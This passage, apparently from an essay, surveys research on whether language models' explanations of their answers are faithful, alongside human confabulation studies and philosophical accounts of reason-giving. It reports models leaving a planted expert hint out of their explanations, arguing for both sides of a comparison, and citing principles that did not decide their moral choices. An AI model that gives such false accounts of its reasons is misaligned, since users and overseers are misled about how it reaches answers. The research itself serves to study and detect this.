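*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested a case closer to the plant user's situation, in which models explained answers they had already given. Each prompt contained a reasoning question and a sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded that a certain option, always a wrong one, was correct. Across 2,116 questions, this sentence raised the rate at which three small models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22%. In a separate turn, the models completed a text beginning "Why did you choose (X)? Because".

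The expert had made the difference in roughly two-thirds of the answers, so accurate explanations would have mentioned the expert often. But for three of the four models that Eftekharizadeh tested, the explanations attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of items, and for the fourth, in 6.4%.

Some of this gap may come from the wording. "Why did you choose X?" can be a request for an argument for X, like the teacher's "how do you get that?", rather than for the cause of the choice. But the true reason, "an expert concluded that it was X", would have been a good answer to either request, because on Brandom's account a speaker can meet a challenge by deferring to someone else who made the claim. The models almost never did this. The explanations they gave instead couldn't have been sound arguments, because X was false, so they neither supported the claim nor reported what produced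 it.

As Eftekharizadeh points out, the model might use information about the expert while writing its explanation without mentioning the expert. To test this, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that represented which option the expert had named, altered the activations along it, and measured the effect on the next word of the explanation. In the most promising case the effect was clear, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the expert's choice, reproduced 61% to 76% of it. One model passed a test of this kind, but the alterations being compared differed in size, so the result is hard to interpret. Eftekharizadeh calls the model's access to this information while it writes the explanation "not established", but doesn't rule it out.

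Tests with planted hints examine particular answers, and the user who asked about the plant wants to know about one such answer. But these tests show only whether an explanation mentions one cause the researchers already know about. A model might mention the expert and still misdescribe everything else it relied on.

Counting mentions can also reward uninformative explanations, as Siegel and colleagues pointed out in 2024. A model that repeated the whole prompt would never leave out an influence, but readers couldn't tell which details mattered. A useful explanation has to mention details that affected the answer more often than details that didn't.

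To test whether a model's stated reasons match what moved its answer, researchers inserted random words into questions. One question asked a model to judge whether "The horses are scrawny" fitted a description of a carriage pulled by four horses. When the researchers added "joyous" before "horses", the model's probabilities for its possible answers shifted by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model explained that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny. The reasoning is odd, but the explanation includes the word that changed the answer.

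Siegel and colleagues made many such insertions and calculated the correlation between how far each word shifted the probabilities and whether the explanation mentioned it. For Llama 2 70B, the largest model they tested, the correlation was 0.41 on questions like the one about horses, but only 0.08 on multiple-choice questions about common sense. The explanations for the multiple-choice questions repeated much of the question, so they mentioned important and unimportant words alike.

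Those figures are for explanations written after the answer. When the same model explained first and answered second, the correlations fell to 0.30 and 0.04. On a third set of questions, the correlation was higher when the explanation came first (0.24) than when it came afterwards (0.17). Llama 2 is an old model and no single result here is strong, but there is no sign in them that reasons are generally less accurate because they come after the answer.

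### Arguing for both answers

Models' answers can also reveal a hidden influence when the prompt contains no hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both questions, or "no" to both, and gave a plausible argument each time.

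At least one argument in such a pair must be bad. If a model tends to give the same answer to similar questions, most likely something about the wording favours "yes" or "no", and the model produces reasons to fit. It is then like the father who changed his reasons for admiring his daughter's playing but never his verdict. A single contradictory pair is weaker evidence, because the model may have recalled the facts differently each time. Even a consistent pattern shows that the stated comparison didn't decide both answers, but doesn't identify what did.

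### Predicting the next answer

Hints stop being informative when models learn to ignore them, and contradictions become rarer as models make fewer mistakes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures what explanations get right. If an explanation reveals the criteria a model uses, it should help someone predict how the model will answer a similar question. This is close to the idea that the conditions under which people would keep a belief show their reasons for it.

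The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading systems at the start of 2026. The models judged from short descriptions whether, for example, a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The researchers paired most descriptions with another from the same dataset that differed in one or two details, and added some moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, for a total of 7,000 pairs. For each pair, they gave a second model the first description and the tested model's answer to it. The second model then predicted the tested model's answer to the other description twice, first without the tested model's explanation and then with it.

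Mayne and colleagues call their measure normalized simulatability gain (NSG). If A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and A₁ is the accuracy with it, then

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Suppose accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79. The gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, which means the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A score of 1 would mean they made every prediction correct, and a negative score would mean they made the predictions worse.

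Averaged over five predictor models, all 18 models had positive scores, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. For GPT-5.2, prediction accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of about 35%, but almost one prediction in five was still wrong. No explanation could prevent every error, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question, but this accounts for only part of the shortfall. Mayne and colleagues estimate that someone who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, compared with the model's actual score of 35.6%.

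They varied at random whether a model gave its explanation before or after its answer, and their main scores combine the two, so the scores don't apply specifically to reasons given afterwards. Hong and Roth (2026) compared the two on general-knowledge questions in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They found that explanations written after the answer were at least as useful for prediction as step-by-step reasoning written before it. Explanations written afterwards improved a weaker model's predictions by 31.5 points on average, and step-by-step reasoning improved them by 30.2. For a stronger predictor, the improvements were 15.6 and 14.9 points.

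Explanations that are useful on average can still include some very bad ones. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading it. Between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model, and the smallest models had the highest rates. The label is a little too strong, since the predictors might have got some of these cases wrong without the explanation.

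One example concerns a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. If it continues ahead, it hits a barrier and kills the four men inside. If it swerves, it kills four women who are crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choice and appealed to a principle of "not taking active measures" that directly harm others. (Mayne and colleagues attribute this principle to GPT-5.2 in their main text, but the wording in their transcripts is Opus's.)

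The researchers then swapped the men and the women. A model that followed either explanation would have continued ahead as before, but both models swerved, again choosing the outcome in which the men died. That fits a preference for sparing women, which neither explanation mentioned, although one pair of choices is too little to establish it. The reversal does show that the stated principle wasn't enough to determine the choice.

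Explanations were generally least informative on these dilemmas, with an average NSG of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so predictors did better without its explanations. There was little sign in the other datasets that models conceal their social biases. When models estimated people's incomes, highly misleading explanations were more likely after changes to education or occupation, but not after changes to race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues think that most of the failures occur because complicated criteria are hard to put into words.

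Like the reported weights that Plunkett and colleagues studied, a prediction test concerns a model's general tendencies. It can show that a model tends to treat short service as a sign that an employee will leave, but not that this tendency produced a particular answer.

### Human predictors

The predictors in that study were language models, and explanations seem to help people less. Hong and Roth also had 28 volunteers predict how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

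The two studies used different questions, so their results don't prove that people are worse than models at using explanations. A volunteer who has to predict a model's view on a new general-knowledge question may need to know what facts it will recall, and the explanation of another answer often won't reveal them. But the volunteers' own notes suggest that explanations can also mislead them. They did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question, but sometimes they dropped a correct prediction because of a persuasive, irrelevant detail. Hong and Roth caution that an explanation can help people predict a model without being a faithful account of its decision.

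### Explaining by editing

Researchers can ask a model what would have changed its answer, instead of asking for reasons in words. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, and whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then had to edit the text as little as possible so that its own answer would change. The researchers gave the edited text back to the model to see whether the edit worked. For example, a model that had called a review negative might replace "dull" with "engaging" and then call the new version positive.

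The smallest models succeeded between 4% and 51% of the time, depending on the task and the model family, and the largest between 87% and 94%. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. This is encouraging because the model's next answer shows whether the edit works, so no outside judge has to decide whether the explanation is good.

Asking models to first list the words responsible for the answer and then change only those usually made their edits overlap more with the passages that people had marked as evidence. But the edits didn't consistently change more answers. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this prompt can make explanations look more human without making them more faithful.

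An edit that changes the answer is weaker evidence than it may seem of what the first answer was based on. Suppose the plant model changes "smooth stem with purple blotches" to "hairy green stem" and then answers "wild carrot". The edit removes evidence for hemlock but also adds evidence for wild carrot, which might outweigh the mention of Socrates even if that mention alone had produced the first answer. Deleting the blotches without replacing them would be a better test. It would also help to know whether another model could have written the same edit, since anyone who reads film reviews can replace "dull" with "engaging" without knowing what moved a particular model's answer.

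### Plausible reasons that happen to fit

Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, then checked whether predictors did as well with the replacement.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in a junior sales job would soon leave. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, while Sonnet cited her low pay and junior position for her age and level of education. A second description of her included a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, but Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly guessed each model's new answer when they had that model's explanation, and guessed wrong when they had the other model's. The two models had first made the same prediction for different reasons,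 and in this case each had described its own reasons.

Most cases were less clear-cut. These are the average NSG scores for the models that Mayne and colleagues compared:

| Model family | With the model's own explanation | With another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

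A model's own explanation was better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. Some of the advantage may come from models reading their own reasoning traces, but the Gemma models, which don't write traces, had an advantage too.

Yet the other model's explanation supplied 88% to 95% of the benefit. That model had no access to what happened inside the model whose answer it was explaining, so it could only offer reasons why someone might sensibly give that answer.

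Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, raise a similar worry about their own results. They repeated the word-insertion test with 62 models and found that larger models' explanations were better at picking out the words that mattered. But half of the models, which had no training in following instructions and were imitating explanations that people had written, did about as well as others of the same size. The researchers suggest that if a problem has one natural solution and the model is competent, the most plausible explanation will match what the model did, whether or not the model is recounting it.

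If the plant model used the stem, then "I went by the stem" is true, even if the model wrote it only because botanists use stems. But when a model reaches its answer in an unexpected way, the plausible explanation is false, as it was for 36 + 59. A good average score is weak evidence that explanations are accurate in such cases, since most of the score may come from cases where the model did what anyone would have guessed.

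Siegel and colleagues therefore propose testing models on problems with several plausible routes to the answer. Researchers would interfere with some routes and check whether the model correctly reports which one it took. The routes would have to be separable, which could make the hemlock question a poor choice, since the stem and Socrates point to the same plant.

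## People also invent their reasons

Someone who wants to defend the plant model could reply that people are no better. If you ask a friend why she picked her dentist, she will have an answer, but psychologists have found many cases in which answers like hers are wrong. We can call this reply the parity argument:

1. People often misreport why they believe or choose something.
2. We still accept their reasons as meeting the justificatory burden.
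3. Models that misreport their reasons are doing nothing worse than people do.
4. So we should accept models' reasons too.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* uses a similar argument to defend models' explanations. A model with a sound proof can answer "Is that true?" without this defence. The model needs the defence when the question is "What makes you think that?", because a false account of its grounds would then have to count as an answer.

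### Stockings and detergent

In the best-known study, reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have made a difference when the interviewers suggested it.

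Another of their experiments is closer to the plant conversation. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. The researchers expected "ocean–moon" to make students more likely to say "Tide". On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all of the pairs, but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. The mention of Socrates could have influenced the plant model in much the same way, and the model could then have given the blotched stem as a plausible reason.

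Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions by consulting their general ideas about what causes what. In one test of this, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost exactly the same effect, so, as in the comparisons between models, the readers' reports are no evidence of privileged access.

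These experiments don't measure how often people misreport their reasons, because Nisbett and Wilson mostly chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. They also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the influences they studied may not have been the most important ones. Even without the word pairs, 10% of students gave the expected answers. About half of those who gave them after learning the pairs would therefore probably have done so anyway, and a student who explained the answer by saying "My mother uses Tide" may have been right.

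Critics have also questioned whether the shoppers were wrong to deny that position mattered. Shoppers usually chose a pair on the right, but Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that position itself may not have caused this, since people may have compared the stockings one after another from left to right. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested something similar, that shoppers hold off on choosing what they see first.

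*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics wrongly expect introspection to reveal what caused a mental process, when its proper object is the process itself. Suppose a shopper chose the last pair of stockings because it felt softest, and it felt softest because of where it was on the table. She could report her reason accurately without knowing why the pair felt softest. Its position would then help to explain her choice without being her reason for it, much like Jessie's brain lesion. But a friend who wants her advice on stockings would still want to know that the pair's position affected how soft it felt.

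### Defending a choice one never made

A card trick allows a more direct test, because the experimenter knows what the person chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the other photograph.

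People noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including trials where they said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. In the other trials, people explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. Some explanations could only have been invented. For example, a man who had chosen a blonde woman said he preferred the woman he was now shown for her dark hair.

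Like the second chatbot in the plant example, these people could look at the supposed choice and find something to say in its favour.

Raters who didn't know which photographs had been switched found no difference between explanations of switched and unswitched photographs in how emotional, specific or confident they were. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of this result, on which we should presume that people are inventing their reasons unless we have evidence otherwise. That seems too strong, because a true report and a false one can use the same words, as the pupil who really carried the 1 shows. Their similarity is no evidence that both are false. Some explanations also preserved traces of the real choice. One participant holding a photograph of a solemn woman said she had chosen it because the woman smiled.

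The effect is fairly well established. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers have since found it with tastes, financial decisions and eyewitness testimony, among other things. So people do sometimes invent their reasons, and neither they nor their listeners can always tell.

### Whether to call it confabulation

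Psychologists call it confabulation when people give a false account of their reasons and believe it. Many writers also use the word for a chatbot's factual mistakes, such as a wrong date for a battle. *Confabulation* (2024) explains that some prefer it to "hallucination" because it doesn't suggest that models have sensory experiences, and because it is more considerate towards people with mental disorders. *Borrowing Carefully* (Vannacci, 2026) also defends it as the better word.

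Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, would drop both. They have three objections to "confabulation":

- Researchers use it for too many different things, from symptoms of dementia to the ordinary behaviour of young children, so it doesn't give us a clear idea to apply to chatbots.
- If we narrow it to false memories, it requires a speaker who can remember events from a personal past, and chatbots have no such memories.
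- People confabulate partly to make sense of themselves and their experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots are trying to do this.

They suggest that we simply call a chatbot's mistakes "inaccurate" or "wrong".

The objections concern factual mistakes, and they are less damaging when a model misdescribes how it reached an answer. We can avoid the first by saying which kind of confabulation we mean. The objection about memory is also somewhat weaker, because a false account of one's reasons needn't involve a false memory of an event. The comparison with people is closer too, since a model that wrongly says "I carried the 1" is mistaken about itself rather than about an outside fact such as a date. Nisbett and Wilson's account of where people's explanations come from fits this mistake rather well, because the model seems to have taken its explanation from what people generally say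 about addition.

But the third objection still applies. Also, a person who confabulates believes what she says, and we don't know that a model believes its explanations. In Young's experiments, the reasoning trace often mentioned a planted hint that the final reply left out, so the omission looks less like a failure to notice the hint. It is safer to say that a model has given a false explanation of itself. The parity argument still works with this wording, since it only needs people and models to give false accounts, not to have the same state of mind when they do. But calling both accounts "confabulation" from the start makes it easy to overlook differences that the argument has to address.

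### Reasons are for other people

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people reach most of their conclusions by intuition and produce reasons mainly to justify themselves to others or to persuade them. On this view, reasons normally come after the fact. People are lazy and one-sided when they look for reasons for their own views but more demanding when they judge other people's reasons, so a discussion can expose a bad argument that satisfied the person who made it.

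This supports the parity argument up to a point. When a speaker offers a reason to persuade us, we can judge whether it is a good one without knowing whether it came before the assertion, and we can judge a model's reasons the same way. The plant user, for example, could look up whether purple blotches are a sign of hemlock.

When people justify themselves, by contrast, Mercier and Sperber think they also let others know what to expect of them. Suppose a colleague says he missed your party because he never goes out on weeknights. You will probably stop inviting him out on weeknights. If his excuse doesn't match how he behaves, it has misled you, even if staying in on weeknights is a good policy. A model's reasons could serve this second purpose only if they helped us predict what the model would do next.

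We also can't infer how often people's reasons are accurate from a theory about what reasons are for. A friend who explains her vote to win you over may also be telling you exactly why she voted that way.

### When people stop accepting reasons

We accept people's reasons by default, even though people often misreport them, and the parity argument relies on this. But we reject a particular reason when we have evidence that it is false. Once the experimenter reveals the card trick, for example, nobody still thinks that the man chose the blonde woman for her dark hair.

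The same thing happens outside the laboratory. Suppose a manager says she turned down an applicant because he had too little experience. We would normally believe her, but not if we learned that she had hired several people with even less experience, all from her old university. She could not defend her explanation by pointing out that everyone confabulates. Lack of experience might still be a good reason to reject the applicant, but we would no longer believe it was her reason. If the reason she gave isn't what explains her decision, she is in the position of Leite's rationaliser, even if she is sincere.

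It would be equally unfair to dismiss her explanation because some shoppers in the 1970s were wrong about why they had chosen a pair of stockings. Evidence against it would have to concern her own decisions, or those of people in similar circumstances. The plant user should treat the model the same way. Experiments with planted hints, like the experiments on shoppers, use situations that researchers designed to reveal hidden influences, so they don't show that the model is wrong about this plant. But if tests showed that passing remarks often changed the model's identifications and that its explanations rarely mentioned them, the user should stop accepting "I went by the stem".

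So parity is a reason not to demand more of models than of people, but not a reason to ignore evidence about a model that would make us doubt a person. Models should get the same benefit of the doubt only if their reasons are about as reliable as people's in the situations where we ask for them.

### Ordinary claims

Choosing between identical stockings differs from defending most claims, because there is no good reason to prefer any of the stockings. When Dana says that the bridge is closed and someone asks why she thinks so, she answers that she has just driven past the barriers. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be accurate about their reasons in cases like this, where the influence was easy to notice and is a plausible cause of the answer. Dana also remembers seeing the barriers, so she doesn't have to work out how heavily she weighed one consideration against another.

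It is reasonable to think that people explain their ordinary claims more accurately than they explained their choice of stockings, but these experiments don't establish it. Even when people have to report how they weigh things, the best human result that Plunkett and colleagues cite is well above GPT-4o's before it was trained to give such reports. This is some evidence of a difference, although the best result may overstate how well people usually do, and training closed much of the gap. Critics who reanalysed a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows also found evidence that people had some access to what had influenced them.

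Nisbett and Wilson's rule applies to models too. A model's explanation is more likely to be true when the obvious reason is the real one. If people are more reliable in everyday life, it may be partly because their real reasons are more often the obvious ones.

Education could help to explain this. A pupil usually learns to add and to explain addition in the same lesson, so her explanation has a good chance of fitting her method. Lindsey and colleagues think Claude learned the two separately, but the comparison with the pupil is an assumption. Many adults would work out 36 + 59 by adding 60 to 36 and taking away 1. We expect them to say so when asked, rather than recite the method they learned at school, but we would need an experiment to know how often they do.

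The difference in memory also depends on the system. A person may remember where she read that hemlock has purple blotches, while a model that learned it in training usually has no record of the page. But people forget their sources too, and a chatbot that looked the plant up during the conversation may be better able to cite its source than a botanist who learned the sign forty years ago, because the page is still in the transcript.

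### Whether people live up to invented reasons

Perhaps people's invented reasons are acceptable because people go on to act on them. A man who says he chose a woman for her dark hair might start to prefer dark hair, and his explanation would then be a fair guide to his later choices even though it was false about the first one.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, looked for such an effect by letting 40 people choose between the same pairs of faces a second time. When the experimenter had handed over the face they had chosen, they chose it again 93.3% of the time. When the experimenter had switched the faces, they repeated their original choice only 56.6% of the time. People who hadn't noticed the switch repeated it only 43.8% of the time, so more often than not they chose the face they had first rejected.

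Spending longer looking at that face doesn't seem to explain the change. In a second experiment, some people held the rejected photograph for ten seconds, knowing they hadn't chosen it. They returned to their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with about 62% for people who had received a switched photograph and explained their supposed choice. But everyone in that second group believed they had chosen the face and also gave reasons for choosing it, so Johansson and colleagues couldn't tell whether the belief or giving reasons had changed their preferences.

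Strandberg and colleagues asked 140 people in Sweden how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as free homework help for all schoolchildren. The tablet on which people answered then secretly moved two answers to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only read out and confirmed their supposed answers, while the others also explained them. People corrected about half of the altered answers. When they rated the proposals again, both groups had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was still there a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result.

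How long such changes last may depend on the subject. Strandberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Taya and colleagues in which switching faces changed people's preferences at first but had no effect a week later. Perhaps people remember an argument about schools better than a remark about someone's hair.

So giving a reason can change what a person thinks afterwards, which fits Leite's idea that declaring a reason can make it one's own. It is a little alarming that some of these people moved closer to a view that a tablet had assigned to them. But the experiments measured whether people kept the conclusion, not whether the reason guided them. Suppose a woman explains her supposed support for homework help by saying that it would benefit poorer children. If this has become her reason, she should be more inclined to support other policies that benefit them, and she should reconsider if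 she learns that only richer families would use the scheme. If she then supports it just as firmly, she is like the father who went on admiring his daughter's playing whatever the recording showed.

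## Whether giving a reason binds the model to it

A woman who defends homework help by saying that it would benefit poorer children has made a second claim and tied the first to it. Other people can challenge the second claim just as they could challenge the first. This holds even though the tablet had altered her original answer and she thought of poorer children only when someone asked her to explain.

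A language model's reasons might count in the same way, even if they played no part in producing its answer. Perhaps the plant model said "hemlock" because it associates the word with Socrates. Once it defends that answer by citing the blotched stem, the user can hold it to that reason, so the model would have done more than write a plausible sentence.

### What a reason commits its speaker to

On a commitment account, giving a reason binds the speaker to it because giving a reason is a way of asserting something. Muhammad, following Brandom, describes a reason for a claim as a further claim that can entitle the speaker to the original one, or restore an entitlement that is under threat. Whether it can do so depends on what else is true. In one of Brandom's examples, "It's red" is a good reason to think that a raspberry is ripe, but also a good reason to think that a blackberry isn't.

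When the plant model says "It's hemlock, because the stem has purple blotches," the user can ask whether the stem really has blotches, whether hemlock has them, and whether similar plants have them too. If one of these challenges succeeds and the model has no other reason to give, it must withdraw "hemlock" or admit that it is guessing. The model has this obligation even if it never acknowledges it. Brandom distinguishes the commitments speakers acknowledge from those that follow from what they have said, and speakers have to answer for both.

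But a speaker who gives up a reason doesn't always have to give up the claim it supported. Suppose Dana learns that the barriers she drove past were at a different bridge. She should stop citing them, but if the traffic police also announced the closure, she can go on saying that the bridge is closed. A speaker can go wrong by keeping a claim that has lost all its support, or by dropping one that still has enough.

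A reason can bind even a speaker who ignores it, as a promise binds someone who breaks it. If we grant that a model makes assertions, then its ignoring a reason it gave doesn't show that it never took on the commitment. But a commitment that the model never honoured would be useless to the user, so it matters what models do when a reason they have given fails.

### One answer about AI companions

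In November 2025 Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet for 150 to 200 words on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He read the answer as a set of four commitments:

- **C1:** Autonomous adults should generally be free to choose their relationships and technologies.
- **C2:** AI companions can give "genuine comfort" and help people who are isolated or socially anxious.
- **C3:** They also carry real risks, such as dependency, social withdrawal and loss of privacy.
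- **C4:** A ban would be disproportionate, and governments should regulate instead, for example with age limits.

C1 and C2 support C4. C3 counts against it, but the answer treated the risks as ones that regulation could manage.

Muhammad then asked the model to reconsider in harsher terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model added three commitments: that dependency can damage people's ability to form real relationships (C5), that targeting people for profit exploits their loneliness (C6), and that it is troubling for companies to make money from manufactured emotional bonds (C7). It still opposed a ban and called for stronger regulation, pointing out that we regulate social media, games and dating apps without banning them.

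Muhammad thinks C6 should have affected C1, because a choice manipulated by a company is hardly free. He also says the comparison with social media needs a further argument for why this kind of exploitation calls for regulation rather than a ban. The model's conclusion could still be right, since one can oppose both manipulative selling and a ban on the product. But the model had given free choice as a reason, and its answers never addressed whether that reason still held.

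Finally, he asked the model to suppose long-term studies had found that AI companions significantly increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model agreed that this would contradict the benefits it had described. It also replaced C4 with a conditional version, which Muhammad calls C4′, saying that bans may be justified if the harms are serious, widespread and impossible to mitigate, but that regulation is better otherwise.

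But the model never withdrew C2. It mostly discussed the evidence hypothetically, with phrases such as "if the data showed", and asked whether the harms might be concentrated among vulnerable people or whether a ban would create a black market. Muhammad thinks the model described what a revision would look like without making one, whereas a person in its place might have admitted that the appeal to comfort no longer held up.

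This seems a little harsh. Cigarettes comfort smokers and also harm them, so C2 could be true whatever the studies found about long-term health. The model might have owed a clarification rather than a retraction. The studies were also imaginary, and "if that were so" is a natural way to answer someone who has asked you to suppose something. Muhammad replies that he doesn't object to caution in general, only to hedging that let the model describe the defeat of its claim without accepting the evidence that would defeat it. But someone who asks a hypothetical question is asking for that kind of answer.

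Muhammad accepts that the test is narrow and the standard is strict. The test consists of one conversation, and the model might have replied differently if he had run it again. He also had to judge for himself what the model was committed to, on a question where sensible people disagree about how much the evidence should change their views. The exchange illustrates well how a speaker can seem to revise a view while keeping the reasons for it, but it is very little evidence of how often models do this.

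### Taking the reason away

A stronger test would use claims whose correct revision we know. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) comes close. In its simplest task, the rule is to choose the candidate who has priority, or the highest scorer if nobody has priority. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. B is still the right answer, because B has the highest score. In a matching case, they swap B's score with another candidate's, so that B wins only by priority and the answer should change when the priority statement is withdrawn.

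Ten open-weight models all chose correctly at the start. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same. When they wrote a brief reason before answering, their accuracy in the cases where the answer should have stayed the same rose to 74.5%. After the researchers withdrew a candidate's priority, a model sometimes mistakenly treated that candidate as eliminated and compared only the other two.

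These models usually changed an answer when it had lost all its support, but often also changed it when another support remained. The results varied greatly between models. Qwen3-14B changed its answer whenever it should have, but kept it in only 17.1% of the cases where it should have. For Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, the rates were 96.8% for changing its answer when it should have and 91.1% for keeping it when it should have.

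On a set of logic problems, accuracy was again much higher when the answer should change (81.3%) than when it should stay the same (30.9%). Whenever the answer should change, the right new answer was "Unknown", so a model could do well on those cases by answering "Unknown" after any withdrawal. On problems where models had to work out where someone was from reports of people's movements, accuracy was instead slightly lower when the answer should change.

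Telling the models to judge by the remaining evidence improved their accuracy on unchanged answers by only 3.2 points on average. Training five of them on the candidate task brought their scores on that task close to 100%, but raised their accuracy on unchanged answers in the other tasks by only 2.0 to 6.0 points on average. The trained models may have learned how that task works more than how to reconsider a conclusion.

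Park and colleagues supplied the supporting facts themselves and never asked the models why they had chosen a candidate. Their experiment therefore shows how models respond when a claim loses support, not whether they stand by reasons of their own. We could adapt it to test this:

1. Describe a plant to the model, ask what it is, then ask for its reasons and whether it has any others.
2. Make several copies of the conversation and continue each one differently. In one copy, the user takes back a detail that the model cited: "Ignore what I said about the stem, I was looking at another plant." In another, she takes back an equally informative detail that it didn't cite. In others, she corrects the day on which she found the plant, or only asks "Are you sure?"
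3. Ask again what the plant is, many times for each copy, since the model chooses its words partly at random.
4. Repeat all this with descriptions in which another detail is enough to identify the plant, so that the answer should survive the loss of the cited one.

If the cited detail was the model's only good evidence, the model should give up its answer, or become less confident in it, when the user takes the detail back. We could measure how closely the answer follows the stated reason by subtracting one probability from another:

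D = P(drops the answer | cited detail withdrawn) − P(drops the answer | uncited detail withdrawn)

Suppose the model drops "hemlock" 80% of the time when the detail about the stem is withdrawn and 75% of the time when the uncited detail is withdrawn. D is then only 0.05, so the model is mostly reacting to being corrected. If the rates were 80% and 10%, D would be 0.70, and the model would be treating the stem as a reason for its answer, as it claimed.

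Models can be very sensitive to small changes. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that removing a comma can change a model's output. Without the other copies for comparison, we might mistake this sensitivity for adherence to a reason.

A speaker whose reason fails may also look for a better one. If the model can no longer rely on the stem, it may cite the leaves instead, provided they are good evidence. The user could then withdraw the detail about the leaves too, and continue until no evidence is left. A model that still answered "hemlock" just as confidently would be like the father who always found another reason to admire his daughter's playing.

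Running the same withdrawals in conversations where nobody had asked for reasons would also help. If the model dropped "hemlock" just as often in those, the stem was probably supporting the answer whether or not the model cited it. If the model dropped "hemlock" more often after citing the stem, giving the reason had itself made the answer depend on the stem, much as Leite thinks a sincere declaration can. In either case, the user could hold the model to its reason.

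*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a different test. A model answers a question with its own explanation in its context, edits the explanation as little as possible so that it supports another answer, and then answers again in a new session with the edited version. If the model switches to that other answer, the test counts the original explanation as faithful. But a model could pass by going along with whatever it reads. The edited explanation also adds support for another answer, as did the edits that Kalyvas and colleagues studied, whereas retracting a detail only removes support.

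The proposed test works only for reasons that the user can take back. She can withdraw her description of the stem, but not the fact that hemlock has purple blotches. If she simply denies that fact, the model should keep asserting it.

### Playing the game or imitating it

Even if a model passed this test, philosophers would disagree about whether its reasons bound it. They often discuss the question in terms of the "space of reasons", Wilfrid Sellars's phrase for the practice in which people justify what they say. Marchettoni (2025) argues in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* that an AI system can belong to this space if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons, and that the extreme complexity of neural networks doesn't rule this out.

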